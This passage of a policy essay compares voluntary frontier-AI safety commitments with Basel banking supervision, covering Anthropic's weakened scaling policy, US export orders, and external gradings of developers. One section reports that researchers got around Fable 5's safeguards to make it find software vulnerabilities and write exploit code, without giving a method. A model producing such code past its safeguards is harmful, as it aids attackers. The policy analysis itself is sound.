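Writers on frontier AI seem to have used the intermediary model more than orchestration theory. The most direct application is *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to the kind of scheme they propose. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that if industry writes the technical standards instead, private companies end up making choices about values that the public should control. In a 2023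 version of the paper, they observed that AI governance already relied heavily on private standard-setters, auditors and certifiers as intermediaries. They propose licensing private regulators, which developers would have to pay for oversight and which governments would hold to public safety goals. They hope competition will attract investment in better technology for regulating AI.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Ball compares his plan to bank supervision, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The comparison is weak where capture is concerned, since a bank cannot opt out of supervision. LawAI's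 title refers to the worry that developers could choose among certifiers competing for their business, and the RIT model includes the same worry about shopping for auditors. A follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal), stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary.

A working paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) compares firms that help companies comply with AI rules with the traditional gatekeepers of financial markets. Both monitor companies and signal to others that those companies can be trusted. But the paper finds the differences large enough to rule out strict liability, which would make a gatekeeper pay for failures even if it was not at fault. It recommends transparency and governance rules instead.

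### The promise that could cost the most

According to Abbott and colleagues, orchestration is likely to fail when the orchestrator asks a third party to risk heavy losses. Italian states in the Renaissance hired military contractors but could not make them fight battles that threatened their lives and livelihoods. Early modern rulers who relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes had trouble taxing the notables themselves.

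These examples concern intermediaries, but the reasoning also applies to a company that has to judge its own model. Most of the Seoul promises, such as publishing a framework or assigning staff, are fairly inexpensive to keep. Paragraph IV could require a developer to give up its most valuable product, and encouragement from governments is least likely to be enough there. The theory favours delegation for such tasks, with payment and credible threats, but delegation requires a governor that can grant authority and take it away.

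Neither theory can determine whether a particular developer cares enough about safety to accept the loss. In both theories, a weak arrangement is not always a bad one. Abbott and colleagues argue that where delegation is not possible, an arrangement should be compared with no governance at all. By that standard, the Seoul commitments were a reasonable result for Britain and Korea, which could not regulate most of the signatories at home. The standard is harder to apply to the United States, where more than half of the signatories have their headquarters and Congress could have legislated.

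## Who must answer to whom when a promise is not kept?

A developer that kept its Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model could lose a great deal of money, so it matters whether anyone could hold the developer to that promise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court, parliament or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

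The consequences can be informal. Bovens includes bad publicity as well as fines, and notes that someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens still requires that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also does not count transparency as accountability, since a company can publish a report that nobody is responsible for examining.

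### A bank below its buffer and a developer past its threshold

The bank in the earlier example had common equity of 6% when it needed 7% to fill its buffer. The bank would notice the shortfall first, because it calculates the ratio and regularly reports it to its supervisor. The supervisor's examiners can check the figures, question managers and ask how the bank plans to rebuild its capital. Judging the bank is fairly easy because the rule fixes the number in advance, although the bank and its supervisor may disagree about how to weight a loan. The limit on dividends then applies, and the supervisor can add further measures. Banks are allowed to use their buffers, so all of this can happen without anyone accusing the bank of breaking a rule.

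The supervisor has to answer to others in turn. Michelle Bowman had to tell Congress when the Federal Reserve would finish its overdue Basel rules, and Better Markets sued the Federal Reserve over how it was writing them. The other members of the Basel Committee can also question a supervisor, but they cannot penalize it.

If a frontier model instead passes a threshold that its developer set under the Seoul commitments, the developer would probably be the first to know, because it runs or commissions most of the tests, but it might not be sure. The text in AGORA states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) found this much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was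 high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic says that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution, but a less careful developer could cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

No outside body has the job of demanding an explanation from the developer. Under the Seoul text, companies "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely, but only through their own internal governance. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Six AI companies went further in September 2026, when they signed an accord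 at the White House. It calls for an external auditor and an independent board committee to receive the auditor's reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A board committee can be a forum in Bovens's sense, which includes superiors. It can question managers and, if the board backs it, stop a release. But directors also have to consider what the company would lose by withholding its best model, and the accord is voluntary. Outsiders can criticise the company and customers can leave. A government can do more only if it has legal powers that do not depend on the pledge.

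### When breaking a pledge can break the law

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that international standards bodies such as the Basel Committee worked because non-compliance carried penalties. When compliance is voluntary, he told TechCentral, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He is right about banks, although their penalties come from domestic law. Company pledges can also have legal consequences, at least in the United States, but the law there punishes companies for misleading people, not for the dangerous conduct itself.

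Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove intent to mislead. A company that publishes a privacy policy and ignores it can therefore break the law even if no law required it to have one. The same could apply to a safety pledge. If a developer told customers that it had tested a model for particular dangers when it had not, the FTC could demand documents, question staff and bring a case.

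The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. When it accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, the settlement imposed new duties but no fine. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC concluded that it had violated the settlement. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. Customers cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act themselves, though many states have similar laws that let them sue.

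Proof is a bigger obstacle for the Seoul promises. A claim that a company will reduce risk "adequately" is much harder to disprove than a claim that it carried out a test, especially when the company decides what is adequate. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, and probably few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's safety framework.

Investors might care more about whether a developer keeps its promises. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits false or misleading statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. Both investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can sue, but they must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Courts often dismiss vague statements of good intentions as "puffery"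 that no sensible investor would rely on. Investors must also show that the deception cost them money, and a developer that broke its promise and released a profitable model might harm the public without harming its shareholders.

Neither law does much when a company openly withdraws a promise. Once the company has announced the change, a later decision to release a risky model no longer contradicts what it has told its customers and investors. They might still have a claim about what it told them before the change.

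On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation may concern matters other than broken pledges. In October Crowell & Moring listed the FTC and the SEC among the authorities investigating alleged harms from AI with "increasing aggressiveness", but did not mention charges against any developer. The same month the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI. One of its four leaders is the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who therefore has a part in promoting the industry his agency is investigating.

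### How developers weakened their promises to pause

The clearest test of the Seoul commitments so far is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework since 2023. Version 2.2 (2025) required stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

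The first version of Anthropic's promise already let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund found that the second version widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise was unconditional.

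Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its announcement added that governments had been slow to act and that some of the safeguards it expected to need were more than any single company could provide. For instance, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

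Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its unconditional commitments include the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it already had. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger security against theft by governments, but promises to follow its industry recommendations only if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. It also introduced regular reports on the overall risk from its models and public safety goals on which it will grade itself.

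In his AI newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first. They thought the promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have warned governments much more strongly than a report could. They also pointed out that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

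They came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They argued that keeping the promise and then using the exception would tempt the company to claim that its model added little risk when it added a lot, and that it was better to admit the constraint and publish more. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that the earlier promise would probably have failed when it was most needed. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. Those third parties would be a forum in Bovens's sense.

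British and EU regulators made a similar argument for delaying parts of the 2017 Basel package. Their banks still had to meet the older rules, whereas no domestic rule would have required the pause that Anthropic had promised. Developers could instead agree to slow down together, but Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination of this kind.

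Companies other than Anthropic have also qualified their commitments. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it said so publicly. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that in July 2026 a panel of outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that both companies, along with Anthropic and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and Axios notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

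### What the Seoul text allows

The Seoul signatories may change their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons for them. The table compares the main changes in version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe them, with the Seoul commitments.

| Change | Reason Anthropic gave | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| No promise to stop if risk is unacceptable | A lone pause would leave less careful developers in the lead | Paragraph IV still contains such a promise |
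| Security against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | One company cannot easily achieve it alone | Paragraph III lets each company choose its mitigations |
| Safeguards set out for the next level of capability only | Planning further ahead was "overly rigid" | Paragraph II does not say how far ahead to plan |
| References to radiological, nuclear and cyber risks removed | None in the new policy | Changes need public reasons |
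| Risk reports every three to six months | An earlier report of this kind had been useful | Goes beyond paragraph VII on public reporting |

Dropping the promise to stop is the hardest change to reconcile with the Seoul text. The clause on changes covers the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise in IV not to develop or deploy a model whose risk they cannot control. On a generous reading, Anthropic could drop that promise as long as it explained why, and it published a long explanation on the day of the change. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it measures and reduces risk but must still keep the promise in IV. The Seoul text gives nobody the authority to decide between these readings.

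The removal of some risk categories is a smaller change, but it may be less consistent with the text, because Williams and Freund found no explanation for it in the new policy. Anthropic does keep a public log of its revisions. In April it clarified two passages that readers had asked about, so outsiders can sometimes get an answer even though they have no right to one. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

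It is unclear whether the British or Korean government has asked Anthropic, or any other signatory, to explain a change. Either government could ask, but the commitments do not oblige a company to reply. They also call for companies to share confidential information with "trusted actors" such as a company's home government, which for Anthropic is the US government. Such conversations might never become public.

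### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but not because of a broken pledge. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The company adds that several less capable models could do the same.

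On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

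The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

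Both grounds are open to doubt. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Letting somebody use a model over the internet may also not count as exporting it. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, but the essay argues that this reply is weak.

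In Bovens's terms, Commerce imposed the consequence first and heard the explanation afterwards. It soon had to explain itself as well. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence behind the order. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

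The US Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep these commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Like the Seoul promises, these commitments concern a company's own conduct, but Anthropic made them to a department that can question it and switch off its product, while the Seoul signatories answer to no equivalent body for their promises.

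A bank can read the rule that its supervisor will apply, but Anthropic could not have known in advance which finding would lead Commerce to act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, called Commerce's order "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient. Kessler seemed to find it useful that this tool remained available. When Congressman Ami Bera asked him whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's June order, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

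## How do the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board check countries?

Members of the Basel Committee promise in its Charter to undergo reviews of their rules. The Seoul text contains no such promise from AI companies. The Committee carried out no such reviews for most of its history. Das and Byres (2024) recall in *Basel Committee at 50* that it left implementation of the standards to each jurisdiction and assessment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Both men helped run the system that replaced this arrangement, Wayne Byres as the Committee's secretary general and Udaibir Das as its head of Basel III implementation.

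After the financial crisis, many people doubted the capital ratios that banks reported. In 2012 the Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP). It tracks when members adopt each standard, compares their rules with the Basel text, and studies whether banks in different countries calculate their ratios the same way.

### Dates and outcomes

Members report their own progress on each standard. A table in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), its report on the European Union, gives the scoring used at the time. A score of 1 meant that a jurisdiction had not published a draft rule, and 4 meant that the final rule was in force. For rules that were due, green meant that the jurisdiction had finished, yellow that it had started, and red that it had done nothing. Self-reporting is reasonable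 here because anyone can look up whether a law exists.

Jurisdictions can now also get a bad grade for being late. Under the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025), a jurisdiction that has not published all its final rules for the 2017 package by 1 January 2028 will be graded non-compliant, the lowest grade, until it does. This deadline is lenient, since it falls five years after the package was due. The Handbook also treats any transitional arrangement that is not in the Basel text as a deviation, so reviewers will probably have to count the EU's temporary multiplier for trading risk as one.

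The studies of outcomes are the only part of the programme that compares banks with one another. Banks in two countries with identical rules can still report different figures, because many large banks use their own models to weight their assets by risk. For a study of lending published in July 2013, the Committee asked banks to rate the same borrowers. It found that differences between their models could move a capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The Committee carries out these studies only when it sees a need.

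### One assessment, from questionnaire to grade

The EU's assessment took about fifteen months. It covered the nine member states then on the Committee, including the United Kingdom. Those nine states' banks held 45% of the world's banking assets. The EU authorities began by completing a questionnaire on how their rules matched the Basel standards. Mark Zelmer, a senior Canadian supervisor, led the review by six technical experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States.

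The team compared EU law with the Basel text and listed the points where EU law seemed weaker. Under the Basel Committee's current Handbook, two people review each subject. One goes through the rules and flags anything that does not clearly comply. The other strikes out differences in wording that would not change the result.

In September 2013 the team and the EU authorities agreed on the procedure. In January 2014 the reviewers met banks and analysts in the UK and discussed their observations with the EU authorities. In March they met supervisors and banks in France and Germany. Under the Handbook, reviewers can also meet banks without the supervisor present.

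The reviewers then had to decide how much each deviation mattered. They took a sample of 20 banks, including all 14 EU banks classed as global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. For each measurable deviation, they looked at how much it had raised the banks' reported capital ratios. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, made the calculations and gave the team only summary figures, to protect the banks' anonymity. According to the Basel Committee's report, the team accepted the quality of the data "in good faith", but the EU had to prove that a deviation was not material.

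The team presented its draft to the EU authorities in June 2014 and assigned the grades. Rules had to be in place by the end of that month, or very shortly afterwards, to count. A separate review team, with members from Brazil, China, Japan, the United States and the Committee's secretariat, checked the draft. The draft then went to a board of senior Committee figures and finally to the Committee, which published it on 5 December 2014 with a reply from the EU.

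The Handbook contains several protections against bargaining over grades. The Committee approves reports by consensus. The jurisdiction under assessment can comment but takes no part in the decision. If some members still disagree, the report records their views in a footnote. The policy group reads drafts before the Committee does, but it does not see the grades.

The reviewers grade each component of a standard and then the rules as a whole. Stricter rules in one area do not offset weaker rules in another. The reviewers choose among four grades based on how much the deviations from the standard, taken together, affect financial stability or fair competition between international banks.

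| Grade | Effect of the deviations |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant (called "materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the jurisdiction has not adopted the standard |

### The grades of December 2014

The Basel Committee published its reports on the EU and the United States on the same day. Its press releases, *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014), give the results for each component of the capital rules. The United States had one fewer component than the EU because it had not adopted the simpler methods for operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud and system failures.

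| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall grade** | **Materially non-compliant** | **Largely compliant** |

The totals are close, and the EU had slightly more components in full compliance, but its overall grade was lower because its worst component was worse. The current Handbook's rule of thumb is that the overall grade should be no more than one step above the lowest component grade, and both results fit it. Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International Bank Standards* noted that the EU's grade was the lowest the Committee had given so far.

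The EU's non-compliant component concerned derivatives. A derivatives contract is worth less to a bank if the other party becomes less creditworthy, so the bank can lose money even if that party never defaults. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against this risk, a requirement known as the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) charge. EU law exempted contracts with pension funds, many governments and certain non-financial companies, and the reviewers found that the exemptions had materially raised banks' capital ratios.

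Other deviations concerned ordinary lending. The EU multiplied the capital requirement for loans to small and medium-sized businesses by 0.7619, so a loan that would have needed €8 of capital needed about €6.10. This factor is 8 divided by 10.5, so for these loans it cancels out the 2.5% conservation buffer that banks must hold on top of the 8% minimum. The EU authorities said they had introduced the discount because of local economic conditions. EU law also let banks that used their own models for most lending keep government debt permanently under the standard method, where much of it had a risk weight of zero.

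In its reply, the EU disputed several findings, including one about banks that own insurance companies. The European Commission had drafted its law in June 2011, and the Committee added a condition that December in an answer to a "frequently asked question". The EU argued that the answer went beyond the agreed standard, but the reviewers considered it agreed policy and counted the difference as a material deviation. The current Handbook is closer to the EU's position, since it says that such an answer cannot be the only basis for finding a deviation.

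The reviewers gave their lowest grades for the United States to its rules on securitisation, in which banks pool loans and sell claims on them to investors, and to its standard method for calculating market risk.

### What changed after the reviews

Nobody could make the EU act on its grade. The rating agency Fitch pointed out in The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) that removing the main deviations would have required changes to the Capital Requirements Regulation. The EU replied that new legislation on the CVA charge would be hard to justify while the Committee was revising that part of the standard. The only correction listed in the report's annex was a plan to limit the special treatment of government debt through guidelines by 2018.

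*The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. It suggested that the European Central Bank could act in the short term and legislators later. In 2019, legislators instead extended the discount for small-business loans to cover larger ones, and the 2024 law that implemented most of the final Basel package kept both the discount and the CVA exemptions.

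Switzerland responded much faster. The Committee had graded its rules compliant overall in June 2013, with 11 of 14 components compliant and the other three largely compliant, according to the law firm CMS's *BIS* (2013). But the grade came with a proviso that Switzerland would promptly clear up a few remaining discrepancies, according to the *Annual Report 2013* of the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA). FINMA amended its circulars, its published guidance on how it applies the law, and the new versions took effect on 1 January 2014. The government also consulted on small changes to its capital ordinance.

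New rules count towards a jurisdiction's grade if its authorities issue them before the cut-off date, and a jurisdiction that needs more time can ask for a postponement, normally of up to three months. After the report is published, a jurisdiction that has changed its rules significantly can ask the Committee to raise its grade. The Basel Committee says in the EU report that the authorities had dealt with several of the team's initial findings before the report was finished.

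It is harder to say how many rules the programme has changed. In its December 2014 press releases, the Committee said that "many assessed jurisdictions" had already amended their regulations, but gave no total. PwC's *Basel Committee publishes follow-up reports on Basel III implementation assessments* reports that the Committee later published overviews of what members had done about deviations by the end of 2017. Even a total would need careful reading, because a corrected definition in a circular and a repealed exemption would each count as one change. FINMA's *Positive assessment of Swiss financial market regulation* (2013) described the Swiss discrepancies as largely uncontentious and said they had no material impact. They were therefore much easier to fix than discounts that the EU's legislators had chosen deliberately.

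### The FSB's peer reviews and the IMF's assessments

The FSB runs two kinds of peer review. A country review covers one jurisdiction, often to check what it has done about earlier IMF advice. A thematic review covers how all members have handled a single subject, and the first, in 2010, was about bankers' pay. Both are broader than the Basel Committee's assessments and can consider how authorities are organised and what powers they have. They normally end in recommendations instead of an overall grade, which makes it harder for outsiders to see quickly which members have fallen behind.

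The IMF and the World Bank began their Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999. They use their own staff and outside experts, so the assessors are less dependent on colleagues from other supervisors. The assessors examine the stability of the whole financial system, and may also assess a country against the Basel Committee's core principles for supervision, which cover how supervisors actually work as well as what the rules say. The IMF normally assesses the largest financial centres every five years. One team visited Switzerland in September and December 2013, a few months after the Basel reviewers, and its report, *Financial System Stability Assessment* (Enoch and Segoviano, 2014), is dated April 2014.

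### What a good grade did not show about Credit Suisse

The Basel reviewers spent the week of 8 April 2013 in Switzerland. They met officials from FINMA, audit firms and a range of banks, including both of the country's global systemically important banks, according to an extract from their report reprinted by Finadium, a financial research firm. Those two banks were UBS and Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, when customers were withdrawing their money after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover by UBS with public support.

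At the end of 2022 Credit Suisse had reported a common equity ratio of about 14%, twice the 7% needed to fill the conservation buffer. The Committee's grade was not necessarily wrong. In 2013 its reviewers checked whether Swiss capital rules matched the Basel text, and the rules mostly did. Under the Committee's Handbook, reviewers do not assess how effective supervision is, and they are not expected to verify that banks apply the rules that comply with the standard. The 2013 grade also did not cover the newer rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it, which mattered more in the final weeks.

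Some of the most important decisions about Credit Suisse were not in the rulebook. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that had made the capital of the group's main operating company look stronger. FINMA granted it four years after the Basel review, but a new review of the general rules could easily have missed it too, because it applied to only one bank. The FSB did look at supervision in its peer review of Switzerland, which recommended more resources for FINMA and stronger powers to intervene early, but it published that review in February 2024, almost a year after Credit Suisse's collapse.

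Investors can therefore learn from a jurisdiction-level review that a 14% capital ratio means roughly the same in Zurich as in Singapore. A bank's own supervisor judges whether the bank is sound, and these reviews only occasionally examine how well the supervisor does its job.

### Are the reviewers too close to the people they review?

The reviewers come from authorities that will be under review themselves. An official from the Federal Reserve helped check the EU report while the Committee was finishing its report on the United States, and another American was on the assessment team. Such officials might go easy on one another, but they also have a reason to be strict, because lenient European rules put American banks at a disadvantage. The EU's grade suggests that foreign reviewers are willing to judge a large member harshly.

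By the end of 2014 the Committee had given final grades to nine jurisdictions and found all except the EU and the United States compliant. The reviewers may have been lenient towards the other seven, although some of those had corrected their rules before the final grade. The EU and the United States were also home to 22 of the 30 global systemically important banks, according to figures in the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014). Their deviations mattered most to the other members, but they were also best able to tolerate a bad grade, since few international banks can stay out of either market.

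Das and Byres argue that the reviews have still been worthwhile, because members have to show their peers and the markets that they have kept their promises, and the reports reveal where they have not. They add that several other financial standard-setters have copied the model. They admit that some members resisted, either to protect national interests or because their banks complained, and that some found the assessments too mechanical. The current Handbook seems to address this last complaint, since its instructions to reviewers repeatedly put substance ahead of wording.

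Das and Byres have an obvious interest in defending a programme they helped run, and they do not discuss Credit Suisse. The Swiss amendments still support part of their case, because FINMA changed its circulars soon after reviewers pointed out the discrepancies. The EU report did no more than put the large deviations of European capital rules from the Basel standard on public record, with an estimate of their effect and the EU's own explanation. The EU's fellow members approved the report.

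## Who checks the AI companies, and what have the checks found?

Nobody has the job of checking whether the Seoul signatories keep their promises. Nonprofits and university researchers have checked on their own initiative, mostly using what the companies chose to publish.

### Counting the frameworks

The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, because it had a deadline. In December 2025, METR's list of companies that had published one included 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published no framework: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two had published something narrower. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung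 had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

METR (2025) had counted the same twelve in March, a few weeks after the deadline. By December xAI had replaced a draft with a finished policy, but none of the other eight signatories had one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence gathered until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework. It is less clear whether the remaining four do.

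METR warns that listing a document does not mean endorsing it, and the count makes some companies look better than they should. Cohere is among the twelve, but METR's summary of the risks in Cohere's framework lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve texts element by element. Several elements correspond to promises in the Seoul text.

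| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |

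The promise to halt in paragraph IV of the Seoul text covers both development and deployment. METR found conditions for halting both in six frameworks (those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), fewer than a third of the signatories. The number has probably fallen since, because Anthropic has removed the promise to pause that was in the version of its policy METR compared.

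METR recorded whether each element was present, not how good it was. Every framework passes on accountability because METR counts even a stated intention to set up oversight. METR also has a stake in such policies, since it introduced the idea in 2023 and offers to help developers write them. This matters less because anyone can check METR's table against the published frameworks.

### Grading the Seoul promises

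A forum post from the time of the summit, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, welcomed the promises but complained that public discussion was mostly about which companies had a safety plan, and that people paid almost no attention to what the plans said or whether the companies followed them.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced grades for the sixteen original signatories on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to publicly fulfil at least one component of the commitments. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both appeared on METR's list of publishers a few weeks later, so having a document was not enough to pass. The Midas Project also thought the risk thresholds were vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft, but it gave several companies credit for addressing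 biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

These grades are the opinion of one campaigning organisation, and some companies may simply have been late when it graded them. A different reader could reasonably set the bar for "vague" elsewhere, since the Seoul text leaves so much to each company's judgement.

### The White House commitments as a test case

The most systematic study covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments.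 They then looked for evidence to answer every question for each of the 16 companies, 480 answers in total.

A company scored 1 on a question if its own publications showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting documents at the end of 2024. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more documents, which they read themselves.

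The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. Companies scored worst on model-weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

The 17% measures what the public can confirm, so a company with excellent security that discloses nothing gets the same zero as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues do not treat it as evidence that most companies leave their models unprotected. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so a promise to guard the weights made little sense for them.

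The study also cannot show what difference the promises made, since some companies were probably testing their models before they signed. But it did find that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were implementing them, a flaw the Seoul commitments share. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, listing what they did about each one.

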